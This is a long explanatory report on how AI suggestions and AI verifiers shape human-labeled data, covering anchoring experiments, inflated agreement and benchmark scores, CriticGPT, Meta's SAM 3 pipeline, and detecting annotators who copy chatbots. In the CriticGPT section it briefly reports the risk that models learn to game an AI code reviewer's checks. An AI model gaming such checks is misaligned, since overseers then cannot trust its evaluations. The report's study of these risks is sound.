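Five people rarely choose exactly the same labels, so the researchers took a majority vote. For example, a quote got the label "Employers" only if at least three of the five applied it.

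### What the suggestions changed

The suggestions saved no time. In the New York test, annotators took an average of 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, probably in part because the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. At $12 an hour, one person's labels for a quote cost about 18 cents in the control group and 26 cents in the group that saw GPT-4's plain list.

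The labels themselves changed much more. This table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that people also applied, depending on how many of the five had to agree:

| Annotators who applied the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. All five annotators agreed most often (38%) when the form highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect. The majority figure was lower (65%) with Llama's suggestions.

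Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer you see. The annotators did not seem to approve suggestions without reading. About 12% failed the test questions hidden among the quotes, with no significant difference between groups. But the researchers had picked test questions that nearly everyone agreed on, so passing them shows only that an annotator could handle easy cases. People who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers, so a vendor could not find the problem by asking annotators how sure they were.

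### The label that went from 4 to 19

One of the 20 labels, "Basing decisions on data", was for speakers who said they had considered data, research or evidence when deciding about vaccination. In the control group, a majority applied it to 4 of the 200 quotes. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, a majority applied it to 19.

Suppose New York's health department downloads the assisted labels to plan a vaccination campaign. The labels include three personal motives for health decisions: not wanting to catch the virus, getting back to normal life, and data. In the control group, data was by far the least common, with 4 quotes compared with 16 for getting back to normal. In the assisted labels, data and getting back to normal are tied. The department might reasonably spend more on charts and study results, and less on reminding people what they could do again once vaccinated.

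Nineteen quotes out of 200 is 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 14%. The control group's figure, 2%, is well outside that range. But the interval accounts only for chance in which quotes were sampled, so calculating it would not protect the department from errors in the labels.

Majority voting can make a moderate influence look large. Suppose 25 quotes are borderline, and each of five annotators, working alone, has a 30% chance of applying the label to any one of them. At least three annotators will then agree on the label for about 4 quotes (16%). If a suggestion doubles each annotator's chance to 60%, a majority will apply the label to about 17 quotes (68%), roughly four times as many.

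The experiment can't establish which count is more accurate. GPT-4's suggestions may have identified people who mentioned evidence and whom unassisted crowd workers missed, or GPT-4 may have applied a broader definition of data. Either way, the health department would treat the results as a description of how New Yorkers talk, although they would also partly reflect how GPT-4 labels text.

Schroeder and colleagues could trace the shift to the model's suggestions because they had saved the suggestions and paid for a control group. A vendor that did neither could not know that anything had changed, and its records would show only that people had approved all 19 labels.

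### When agreement stops being evidence

Buyers often treat high inter-annotator agreement as a sign of good labels, which is sound reasoning when annotators work separately. If five annotators each give the right yes-or-no label 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five will be right on 33% of items and all five will be wrong on only 0.03%, so a unanimous label is almost certainly correct.

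Now give all five the same model's suggestion, which is also right 80% of the time. Suppose that each annotator follows it on half the items and otherwise judges as before. Nobody has become less accurate, but their mistakes now tend to fall on the same items:

| | Independent | Same suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of each annotator | 80% | 80% |
| Items on which all five agree | 33% | 49% |
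| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 94% | 86% |

The majority vote would be wrong more than twice as often, but a buyer who measured only agreement would conclude that the labels had improved.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, give the same warning about studies that judge assisted labels by agreement. They also cite earlier research in which people working alone made fairly random errors, while people correcting a machine's labels made more systematic ones.

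The same thing can happen without the buyer's knowledge if several annotators on a project consult ChatGPT. Their agreement will probably rise, and the buyer may reward them for it. Auditors can correct for some of this copying, but agreement alone gives them no reason to check for it.

### A test whose answers the model helped to write

Developers also use human labels as the answer key when they test a model. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines two questions. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the key, and recall is the share of the key's labels that the model found:

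F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a label appears on 10 quotes in the key, and the model applies it to 20 quotes, including 8 of those 10. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.53. A perfect score is 1.

GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels was 0.47 when scored against the control group's majority labels, and 0.79 when scored against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. GPT-4's answers were identical in both tests, so the difference came from the reference labels, which GPT-4 had influenced in the second test. Its score on one label, "Health Education & Support", rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama's average rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when scored against the labels of people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

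Schroeder and colleagues point out that a model helps write its own test whenever people "approve" its labels and someone later uses them to evaluate it. No careful developer would knowingly allow this. Using a different company's model may not solve the problem. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people, so GPT-4's influence on an answer key could also raise Llama's score.

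An answer key made with an older model can instead make newer models look less accurate than they are. MedCalc-Bench is a widely used test of whether models can work out medical risk scores from patient notes. Its creators used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and scripts to calculate the score. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) found that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. The original labels understated leading models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points, because models lost marks for correct answers wherever the key was wrong.

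The errors that older AI introduced also affected training. Ye and colleagues trained one model on the original labels and another on labels they had recalculated with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model trained on the recalculated labels scored 13.5 points higher on cases labeled by physicians. The physicians worked out most of their answers without seeing either set of labels, so those answers were not anchored to either.

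### Experts, factual tasks and other kinds of suggestion

The MIT experiment used a task on which reasonable people disagree. Its annotators were crowd workers with no special knowledge of the conversations, and the models it used are now well behind the best. Schroeder and colleagues thought experts might be more willing to reject suggestions, but did not test this.

Later studies found that AI help sped up more factual work. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) had 13 clinical research coordinators pull details such as doses and visit schedules from the plans for drug trials. The coordinators finished at least 40% faster with AI help, and the study reports that they were also more accurate. All three authors work for the company whose system they tested. The answer key also came partly from language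 models, with people checking the uncertain cases and a random sample, so it may have favored assisted answers. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* tested a custom chatbot that took information from published health studies. Including time for a person to review the output, this took 22 minutes less per study than human extraction.

People can miss a wrong suggestion even when a task has a right answer. Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 crowd workers greenhouse-gas figures from company reports, along with values supposedly extracted by AI, in which the researchers had planted errors. Participants caught 82% of typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. People who were skeptical of AI did better than those who liked it, and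 a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. The study had no group working without suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better without them.

When participants had to type the correct value after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones. Accuracy hardly changed, but the result matters when a vendor pays annotators by the task. If approving takes one click and correcting takes a minute, annotators earn less per hour when they make corrections.

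Suggestions had a milder effect in a study of video labeling. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 volunteers to mark events in surveillance-style footage and say whether each was normal. Suggestions cut the average time by 23%. Agreement between annotators rose slightly, mostly because they placed the start and end of events more consistently, while the variety of labels they chose barely changed. The annotators accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and gave half of the suggested segments a new label.

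Two differences from the MIT test may explain this. Marking segments by hand is slow, so even a poor suggestion saves effort, and these suggestions evidently needed a lot of correction. But the volunteers never deleted a suggestion, so where the model placed events may still have influenced them, and Gutiérrez and colleagues say their sample was too small to rule out subtler influence.

Experts can also be anchored by a model's suggestions. In *ROBoto2* (2025), experts judged how reliable clinical trials were by editing a model's assessments. The researchers could count the edits, but not how many judgments the experts would have made differently without the model.

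One remedy is to show annotators a model's labels only after they have made their own, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did. The model still found clues they had overlooked, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) goes further and uses models to choose which difficult cases experts should label, then hides the models' answers from them. Both methods lose most of the time saving because a person still has to make the full judgment.

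Schroeder and colleagues suggested that showing a model's confidence, or several alternatives, might also weaken the effect. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) supports only showing alternatives. People checking facts relied too much on a model's verdict when they also saw its confidence, or its evidence and reasoning. Showing them two contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce this overreliance.

### LLM hacking

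The health department in the earlier example was misled about how common a motive was. Researchers also often use labels to compare groups, and even a few errors can then produce a false finding. Suppose a model labels 1,000 sentences from each of two parties' manifestos, and 200 from each party actually favor lower taxes. The model finds all of these but wrongly adds 40 from one party. It is 98% accurate, but it counts 240 sentences for one party and 200 for the other, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.03).

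In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model or prompt leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. They call this "LLM hacking." They took 37 labeling tasks from published social science and had 18 models redo the labels with several differently worded prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each model's.

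Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest did so about half the time. Most of these errors were missed differences rather than false ones. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one in 94% of cases, so a dishonest researcher could easily have obtained a false result. High agreement among the human annotators did not predict that a model's labels would be safe to use.

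These rates depend on treating the human labels as correct. Baumann and colleagues removed items on which annotators disagreed, but some of the remaining labels must be wrong. The models are also dated, and the best was GPT-4o.

Newer models seem harder to manipulate. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested 11 setups on 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026. In one task, the models classified peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, as AI-written or not. Some setups made earlier models label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, the study's threshold for a false effect, but none of the five newest models reached that threshold.

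In the other task, models compared food diaries from two days and judged which day had fewer calories. The right answer was the second day about half the time, and the study counted a result of 53% or more as a false effect. Several recent models reached that threshold, but with 100 diary pairs, chance could easily produce 53%. By the study's calculation, statistical significance required 59%, which only one model reached. Still, *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models with similar test scores can differ enough to change a study's conclusions, so the choice of model matters.

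Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers publish their full method in advance and then run it on the next suitable model to be released, so that they can't tune their prompts to that model. In about 73% of cases, a setup that had produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next. Some of those effects were probably chance results that would have disappeared anyway.

Models made the labels in these studies without anyone approving them. Nobody has measured how much human approval would reduce the errors, but the MIT results suggest it might not help much on subjective tasks. If so, whoever picks the model and writes its prompt could influence the findings through annotators who believe they are judging for themselves.

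A small set of labels made without AI offers some protection against false findings. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, researchers who used 100 human labels and ignored the models found a false difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they simply mixed human and model labels. With so few labels, they also missed more real differences. A researcher would need to know which labels people had made before seeing a suggestion to use this method on an AI-assisted dataset.

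## AI tools that companies give their annotators: CriticGPT and SAM 3

The MIT team gave its annotators suggestions from general-purpose models. OpenAI and Meta instead built tools for the job, and both have described the work in detail. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that helps annotators find mistakes in computer code. Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, outlines objects in pictures. It learned from labels that people and AI systems took turns checking. Contractors using CriticGPT still read every answer, but people never saw many of the labels in Meta's pipeline.

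### Training a model to criticize code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer and comments on passages that look wrong. In one example, a user wanted a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked that the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and objected that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. For example, a path in "/safedir-old" begins with the same characters.

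Much of the training data came from contractors who damaged working code on purpose:

1. A contractor took an answer that ChatGPT had written and added a subtle bug.
2. The contractor explained the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. The contractor ran an existing critic on the code to confirm that it missed the bug at least once in three tries. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs harder to find.
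4. The contractor compared four critiques of the damaged code, three from models and their own explanation, and scored each from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it mentioned the bug and whether it invented a problem.

OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall scores, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model would score highly. Judging by the paper's totals and averages, contractors tampered with about 7,300 answers.

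Planting a bug in code gives everyone a known error to check critiques against. Contractors agreed with each other more when they had this reference, and critic models trained only on unaltered code did much worse. The drawback is that the bugs people plant differ from the ones ChatGPT makes by itself.

A long critique tends to catch more real bugs and also to raise more false ones. OpenAI handled this by having the system generate 28 candidate critiques and choose the one with the highest value of:

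r + λ × n

Here r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a number that OpenAI sets. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and comments on two passages, and another scores 1.5 and comments on five. With λ at 0, the system picks the first. With λ at 0.3, the totals are 2.6 and 3.0, so it picks the second. By setting λ, OpenAI therefore decides how many false alarms an annotator has to deal with, and the annotator may not know that the setting exists.

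### People alone, the critic alone and both together

OpenAI tested CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience programming in Python. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. Some started from a blank form, while others got one already filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

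CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors writing fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to find. The contractors were typical of those OpenAI used, but the researchers thought that better human reviewers surely existed.

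The second test used mistakes that ChatGPT had made and an annotator had already caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and preferred critiques by people using CriticGPT to critiques by people working alone 60% of the time. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95%. A 95% interval for the second figure would run from about 56% to 65%, which is all above 50%, so CriticGPT clearly helped people. The gap between 63% and 60% is too small to mean much. The test also left out mistakes that no annotator had caught, which are the ones a lab most needs a critic to find.

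People working alone raised the fewest false problems and ChatGPT raised the most. People using CriticGPT raised more than people alone but fewer than CriticGPT alone, and their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. Contractors often deleted one of its comments but seldom added one. They mainly removed false alarms, so they probably didn't catch the bugs that CriticGPT missed.

An early critic made no significant difference when contractors judged solutions to competition programming problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running the code, and their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. Models have become much better at programming since 2024, so neither this failure nor the successes are a good guide to what a critic could do now.

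### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

OpenAI also ran a critic over a large part of ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that an annotator had rated "flawless". Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

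The critic's help may not explain all of the fourfold difference in the faults annotators found, because the two groups of answers weren't the same. The 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged, which were presumably worse to begin with. Some contractors may also have accepted false complaints, since people readily accept a model's suggestions. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing a problem the model has invented. A fairer comparison would give a second group of contractors the same flagged answers without the critiques.

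Even so, a flag was useful for deciding what to recheck. Contractors would substantially downgrade about 240 of every 1,000 flagged answers, compared with about 60 of every 1,000 "flawless" answers chosen without a critic.

### Who answers for a bug that everyone missed

OpenAI chose the critic and set λ. It also built CriticGPT from the same starting checkpoint as the ChatGPT models in the study, so the critic may share some of the flaws that caused ChatGPT's bugs. Contractors could overrule any of the critic's comments. When they compared critiques, a more experienced reviewer also checked a random sample of each contractor's tasks (the median was 14%), so a wrong label had an 86% chance of not being checked at the median rate.

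OpenAI's software must have kept a fairly good provenance record during the experiment, because the researchers could count how many comments contractors kept, edited and deleted. Such a record can show that a false complaint came from the model and that a contractor kept it. It is less useful when the model and the contractor both miss a bug, because the saved critique doesn't mention the bug and nobody can tell whether the contractor searched the rest of the code or only checked the comments already on the form.

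A contractor who misses a bug in this way has made a mistake, but OpenAI supplied the draft that drew their attention elsewhere. Only OpenAI could find a pattern in such misses, because it hasn't released the data. The company is therefore much better placed than the contractor to explain and correct these errors.

McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better chatbot. They didn't test this, because it would have meant collecting separate sets of labels with and without the critic and training a model on each. They also warn that a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own, which could make training worse.

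### AI reviewers and graders since CriticGPT

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it was starting to build similar models into its labeling process. Two years later, an internal document prohibited reviewers on OpenAI projects from using AI at all. The two policies could coexist, since a lab can supply a critic model on one project and ban outside chatbots on another.

OpenAI has since applied the idea to its own programmers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that AI systems write more code than people can thoroughly check and that nobody should assume the code is correct. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025), who also worked on CriticGPT, reported that a model reviews every change OpenAI's programmers propose to the company's code. More than 80% of the programmers' reactions to its comments were positive. The model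 reviews code much better when it can see the whole codebase instead of only the changed lines. The same model, Codex, also writes code for the programmers.

Positive reactions show that programmers find the comments useful, but they can't reveal bugs that both the reviewer and the programmer missed. Trębacz named two new risks: that programmers will rely too much on the reviewer and that models will learn to game its checks. A programmer at OpenAI has one advantage over a contractor, because they will probably still be working on the code when it breaks.

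When an AI grades answers, the expert writes the rubric beforehand and may never see the answers, so can't overrule the grader. If a lawyer's rubric for eviction questions gives the wrong notice period, every correct answer loses points. If the rubric is right but the grader misreads "one month" as "30 days", some answers lose points unfairly. Either way, the lab sees only a low total. To find out whether the lawyer or the grader was wrong, it would need to save the rubric version, the name of the grading model and the grader's decision on each item.

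Researchers have also started to turn annotators' comments into checklists for testing AI graders. *EnGRICH* (2026) takes written human feedback from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 collection and has GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, break it into separate points. GPT-5.5 also does the work of evaluating each grader's critique, which involves matching its claims to the human points. The score is a form of F1, the measure used in the MIT experiment:

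F1 = 2M / (a + h)

M measures how much of the critique matches the human feedback, a is the number of claims in the critique, and h is the number of human points. If an annotator made four points and a critique contains six claims, three of which match fully, the critique scores 6/10, or 0.6. Even if the other three claims identify real faults that the annotator missed, the score is still 0.6, and a critique without them would score 0.86. The measure therefore rewards a grader for agreeing with the annotator, even when the grader has found more faults.

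*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares several ways of checking a grader's critique. One method has another model judge directly whether the critique is right. Others measure how much the critique overlaps with everything a human annotator wrote, or with only the main points. To compare these methods, the researchers judged the critiques for 49 examples themselves. The overlap methods assume that a human wrote the feedback. If an annotator had copied it from ChatGPT, a grader would score well for agreeing with ChatGPT.

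### How Meta built the data for SAM 3

SAM 3 takes a picture and a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every object that fits the phrase. Each outline is called a mask. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAM 3* how Meta produced the training data.

In a photograph of a gym, for example, one model proposes the phrase "kettlebell", and another draws a mask around each kettlebell it finds. In mask verification, a checker then accepts or rejects each mask. In exhaustivity verification, a checker decides whether the accepted masks cover every kettlebell. If a kettlebell has no mask, a person adds one by clicking on the kettlebell in an editing tool. People can also reject a phrase if it is too vague to show what should be outlined.

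Meta changed who did the checking as the project went on:

| Phase | Who checked the masks | Data added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | People | 4.3 million image–phrase pairs |
| 2 | People and AI verifiers | 122 million pairs |
| 3 | Mostly AI verifiers | 19.5 million pairs |
| 4 | People | 134,000 video–phrase pairs |

In phase 1, annotators checked masks from an earlier model, SAM 2. Meta trained the first version of SAM 3 on the results and used it to propose masks from then on.

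In phase 2, Meta used the annotators' decisions to train two AI verifiers, one for each check, from its language model Llama 3.2. The verifiers answered the same kind of multiple-choice question as the annotators had. Pairs that passed both checks went straight into the dataset, and people worked on those that failed. Meta retrained SAM 3 six times during this phase. It also began adding phrases for things that SAM 3 detected in a picture but that were not there, such as "tabby cat" for a photograph of a Siamese.

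Phase 3 extended the data to 15 image collections, including rarer subjects and crowded scenes. Meta retrained SAM 3 seven more times and the verifiers three times. Phase 4 covered video. People checked everything and concentrated on clips where the model's tracking was likely to fail.

### Where the doubled speed came from

Carion and colleagues report that AI verifiers roughly doubled the pipeline's throughput. They timed four ways of labeling the same pictures of food and drink, a subject that neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on. The table gives the average number of seconds of human work per image–phrase pair:

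| Method | Object absent | Object present | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person starts with only the phrase | 71 | 236 | 90 |
| A person starts with proposed masks | 70 | 205 | 86 |
| People do both checks and the corrections | 30 | 207 | 50 |
| AI does both checks and people correct | 6 | 152 | 23 |

Giving annotators the model's masks saved almost no time. Splitting the job into separate checks saved much more, and having AI do the checks cut the remaining time by a little over half.

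The overall figures assume that the object is absent in 88.5% of pairs, as in Meta's main dataset. About three-quarters of the time saved by the AI verifiers came from these pairs, where there is nothing to outline. If the object were absent in only half the pairs, the AI verifiers would cut the average time from about 119 seconds to 79, making the work 1.5 times as fast. A company whose pictures mostly contain the object would probably not double its throughput.

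Annotators took longer to label video with the model's help, but they found 9% more objects. In a comparison without AI verifiers, labeling one phrase in one video took about 38 minutes from scratch and 54 minutes when annotators began by checking the model's proposals.

### How the AI verifiers compared with people

On mask verification, the AI verifier averaged 77.7% accuracy and people averaged 75%. On exhaustivity, people were slightly ahead, at 81.8% to 81.1%.

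These figures measure agreement with other annotators. The researchers took items that several people had checked, set one person's answer aside, and treated the majority answer of the rest as correct. A score of 75% means that one annotator agreed with the majority three times out of four. A model that has learned from millions of human decisions should be good at predicting the majority answer, and it would be marked correct when it repeats a mistake that most annotators make. For example, if most of them overlook kettlebells in the background, a verifier that also overlooks them will be marked correct.

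In subjects new to the verifiers, mask verification typically worked as well as human checking from the start. Exhaustivity verification was typically worse than human checking until Meta trained the verifier on a few thousand examples from the new subject. This is plausible, since someone who doesn't know what kefir is can still see that a mask has a ragged edge, but can't tell whether every glass of kefir has a mask.

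The speed test used verifiers with no training on food and drink, and the exhaustivity check tends to be weaker without such training. Carion and colleagues say quality was similar across the four methods, but they base this on the verifiers' general accuracy scores. Some of the extra speed may have come from overlooking objects.

In training experiments, SAM 3 models that learned about food from AI-checked labels eventually did about as well as those that learned from labels people had checked and corrected, as long as the training also included high-quality data on other subjects. Without that other data, the models trained on AI-checked labels did clearly worse, mainly because nobody had added the objects missing from those labels.

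### Which labels a person checked

Meta sorts its training data into four datasets:

| Dataset | Size | Who checked the labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SA-Co/HQ | 5.2 million images, 52 million masks | People or AI verifiers |
| SA-Co/SYN | 39 million images, 1.4 billion masks | AI verifiers only |
| SA-Co/EXT | 9.3 million images, 70.5 million masks | Labels come from outside datasets, with additions by Meta |
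| SA-Co/VIDEO | 52,500 videos, 467,000 tracked objects | People |

The name "SYN" is useful because it sets apart web images whose masks AI systems drew and checked without human help. "HQ", which stands for high quality, is less useful because it covers both labels that people checked and labels that only an AI verifier checked. People checked the 4.3 million pairs from phase 1, which are 3% of the dataset's 146 million, but Carion and colleagues don't say how many of the rest people checked.

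Outsiders can't sort the labels either, because Meta's list of releases includes SAM 3, the code to run it and a set of test data, but not the training data. Meta replaced the verifiers several times, so a useful internal provenance record would have to identify the version that accepted each label. It could also store the verifier's confidence, which the system already calculates for every possible answer.

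It is also unclear how the main test set, SA-Co/Gold, was made. Three annotators labeled each picture in which the object might appear. According to one appendix, they drew their masks without seeing SAM 3's. According to another, annotators accepted or rejected masks that SAM 3 had proposed. SAM 3 reached 74% of estimated human performance on this test, but if its masks influenced the answers, that score may be inflated, as GPT-4's was in the MIT experiment.

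Meta chose every model in the pipeline, and most of them were its own. Annotators can delete or redraw SAM 3's masks, but only in the pictures they receive. Suppose the gym photograph shows five kettlebells, SAM 3 outlines four, and the exhaustivity verifier accepts the result. The picture goes into the dataset, and the next version of SAM 3 learns that the fifth kettlebell is not a kettlebell. No annotator made this mistake or could have prevented it, so neither the annotators nor the data vendor can reasonably be held accountable. Meta is accountable because it decided that the verifier was accurate enough to work alone.

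### Pay and workload

Carion and colleagues say only that SAM 3's annotators received "an hourly wage set by the vendor", and they don't name the vendor. *SAM 2* (2024) uses the same words about the previous model's annotators. Meta discloses how many seconds an annotator spends on a kettlebell but not the annotator's pay. McAleese and colleagues report how long OpenAI's contractors spent on each critique and also give no pay rate.

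Under an hourly wage, unlike piece rates, annotators don't lose money by correcting a mask instead of accepting it. Meta also says it put quality ahead of speed and gave annotators time to research unfamiliar objects.

SAM 3's annotators worked full time in the Asia-Pacific region, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. They had two days of training and then a trial period before their labels counted. The vendor's reviewers checked an average of 10% of annotations, and Meta's researchers looked at small samples and met the vendor every week.

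At the speeds in Meta's test, checking and correcting all 146 million pairs in SA-Co/HQ would have taken about 2 million hours without AI verifiers, or 1,000 people working for a year, and a little under half that with them. Both figures are probably too high, because the unfamiliar foods in the test take longer than cars or dogs. The verifiers also leave annotators with harder work, because AI accepts the easy pictures and people get the crowded scenes, tiny objects and phrases that confused the model. An employer that kept its old hourly targets after adding AI verifiers would be asking annotators to work much faster.

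Meta didn't tell its annotators how it would release the data they labeled, and they can't withdraw their work from it.

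## Auditing labels when annotators may have copied a model

OpenAI and Meta knew what AI had contributed to their labels because they had supplied the tools. A buyer whose annotators secretly use their own chatbots has to look for copying in the finished work. Most quality checks were designed when the main worry was people clicking at random, and labels copied from a good model don't look random.

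### What copying does to the usual checks

Many projects hide items with known answers among the real ones. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a simple version from a project on German TikTok comments, in which some items told annotators which answers to select. The researchers excluded one candidate who got only two of three right and another who passed but barely agreed with anyone else. These checks may not catch annotators who copy a chatbot's answers, because a chatbot can follow an instruction to select "yes" as well as a person can.

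Harder test items can favor annotators who copy a model. Suppose a vendor hides 20 of these items among an annotator's regular tasks and requires at least 16 correct answers. A careful annotator who is right 85% of the time fails about one time in six, while someone copying a model that is right 95% of the time fails about one time in 400.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) explains that agreement between annotators is the usual substitute for an answer key when none exists. But Schroeder and colleagues found that showing annotators the same suggestion can inflate their agreement.

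Comparing annotators with a model can make the wrong group look reliable. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human ratings of English-to-Hindi and English-to-Thai translations agreed with each other at about chance level or worse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much more with one round than with the other. The paper sensibly treats this as a reason to investigate. But if one group of annotators had copied Gemini, their round would have looked more reliable.

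A second review often starts when annotators disagree. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) lists a majority vote, a third annotator, an expert and a discussion as ways to settle the disagreement. If two annotators copy the same wrong answer from a chatbot, they agree, so this kind of review doesn't start. A reviewer who checks every label could still catch the mistake, unless they ask the same chatbot.

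Timing and keystroke logs work best on long pieces of writing. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write texts in an editor that recorded every change. To exclude writing from outside chatbots, they dropped any text containing more than 60 characters pasted from elsewhere. Filtering left 362 of 452 texts, and they call the rule "overly selective". A yes-or-no label leaves much less to examine. The log shows one click whether the annotator thought about the item or read the answer off a phone, and someone copying can wait a minute before clicking to make the timing look normal.

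### Paying people to catch a model's mistakes

Vendors can also use known-answer items to motivate annotators, by paying them according to their results. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) showed that paying this way becomes more expensive as models improve.

In their setting, the buyer supplies a model that is wrong with probability p, and annotators decide how hard to check it. Suppose an annotator who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches that share of the model's mistakes, and the effort feels like a cost of e²/2 dollars. If the buyer pays R dollars per correct label, effort adds R × p × e to the annotator's expected pay. The best choice for the annotator is then:

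e = R × p

To get an effort of 0.5, the buyer must pay $5 per correct label if the model is wrong 10% of the time, and $50 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues proved that if pay depends only on accuracy, including accuracy on spot checks or agreement with other annotators, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero, however complicated the payment rule.

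To remedy this, Yin and colleagues propose making the model give a deliberately wrong answer in a small share of tasks, ρ, and paying a bonus b to annotators who correct it. Effort is then ρ × b, however accurate the model is. With planted mistakes in 5% of tasks and a $10 bonus, effort is again 0.5, and the bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per label. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, so the researchers suggest reusing errors that annotators have already corrected. They tested the scheme on real survey and protein data, but with simulated annotators who responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes.

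A buyer can't plant mistakes in an annotator's own ChatGPT account. The buyer can instead look for items that ChatGPT gets wrong and add them to the dataset, but this makes it less representative, and the next version of ChatGPT may get those items right.

### How reliable AI-text detectors are now

When annotators write text, a buyer can also run it through an AI detector. In 2023 the EPFL team had to build its own classifier for summaries, but commercial detectors have since become much better. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collects the companies' claims, including that Pangram is 99.98% accurate on AI-generated text and that GPTZero mislabels 0.08% of human-written texts as AI-written.

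Some outside tests support these claims. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither product flagged any of 200 human-written texts, although a false-positive rate as high as 1.5% could also produce that result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both products rarely gave an "AI" label to essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose when the researchers also counted its "mixed" labels as false positives.

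Even a false-positive rate of 0.08% is a problem at the scale of a data vendor. If 10,000 honest annotators each write 100 justifications, and each justification has an independent 0.08% chance of a false flag, about 770 annotators will get at least one. In reality the flags would probably fall on fewer people, but some would get several, which would look even more like proof of copying.

Detectors do worse when people and AI write together. Dycke and colleagues asked participants to write some texts with models such as GPT-5.2, and counted a text as AI-generated if at least half of it came from the model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 11.5% of the other texts and Pangram 15.5%. Many of those texts contained some AI writing, and the researchers treated a "mixed" verdict as a flag, so someone who wrote everything alone is less likely to be wrongly flagged. Seven of the eight free detectors in the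 test wrongly flagged at least 95% of the other texts.

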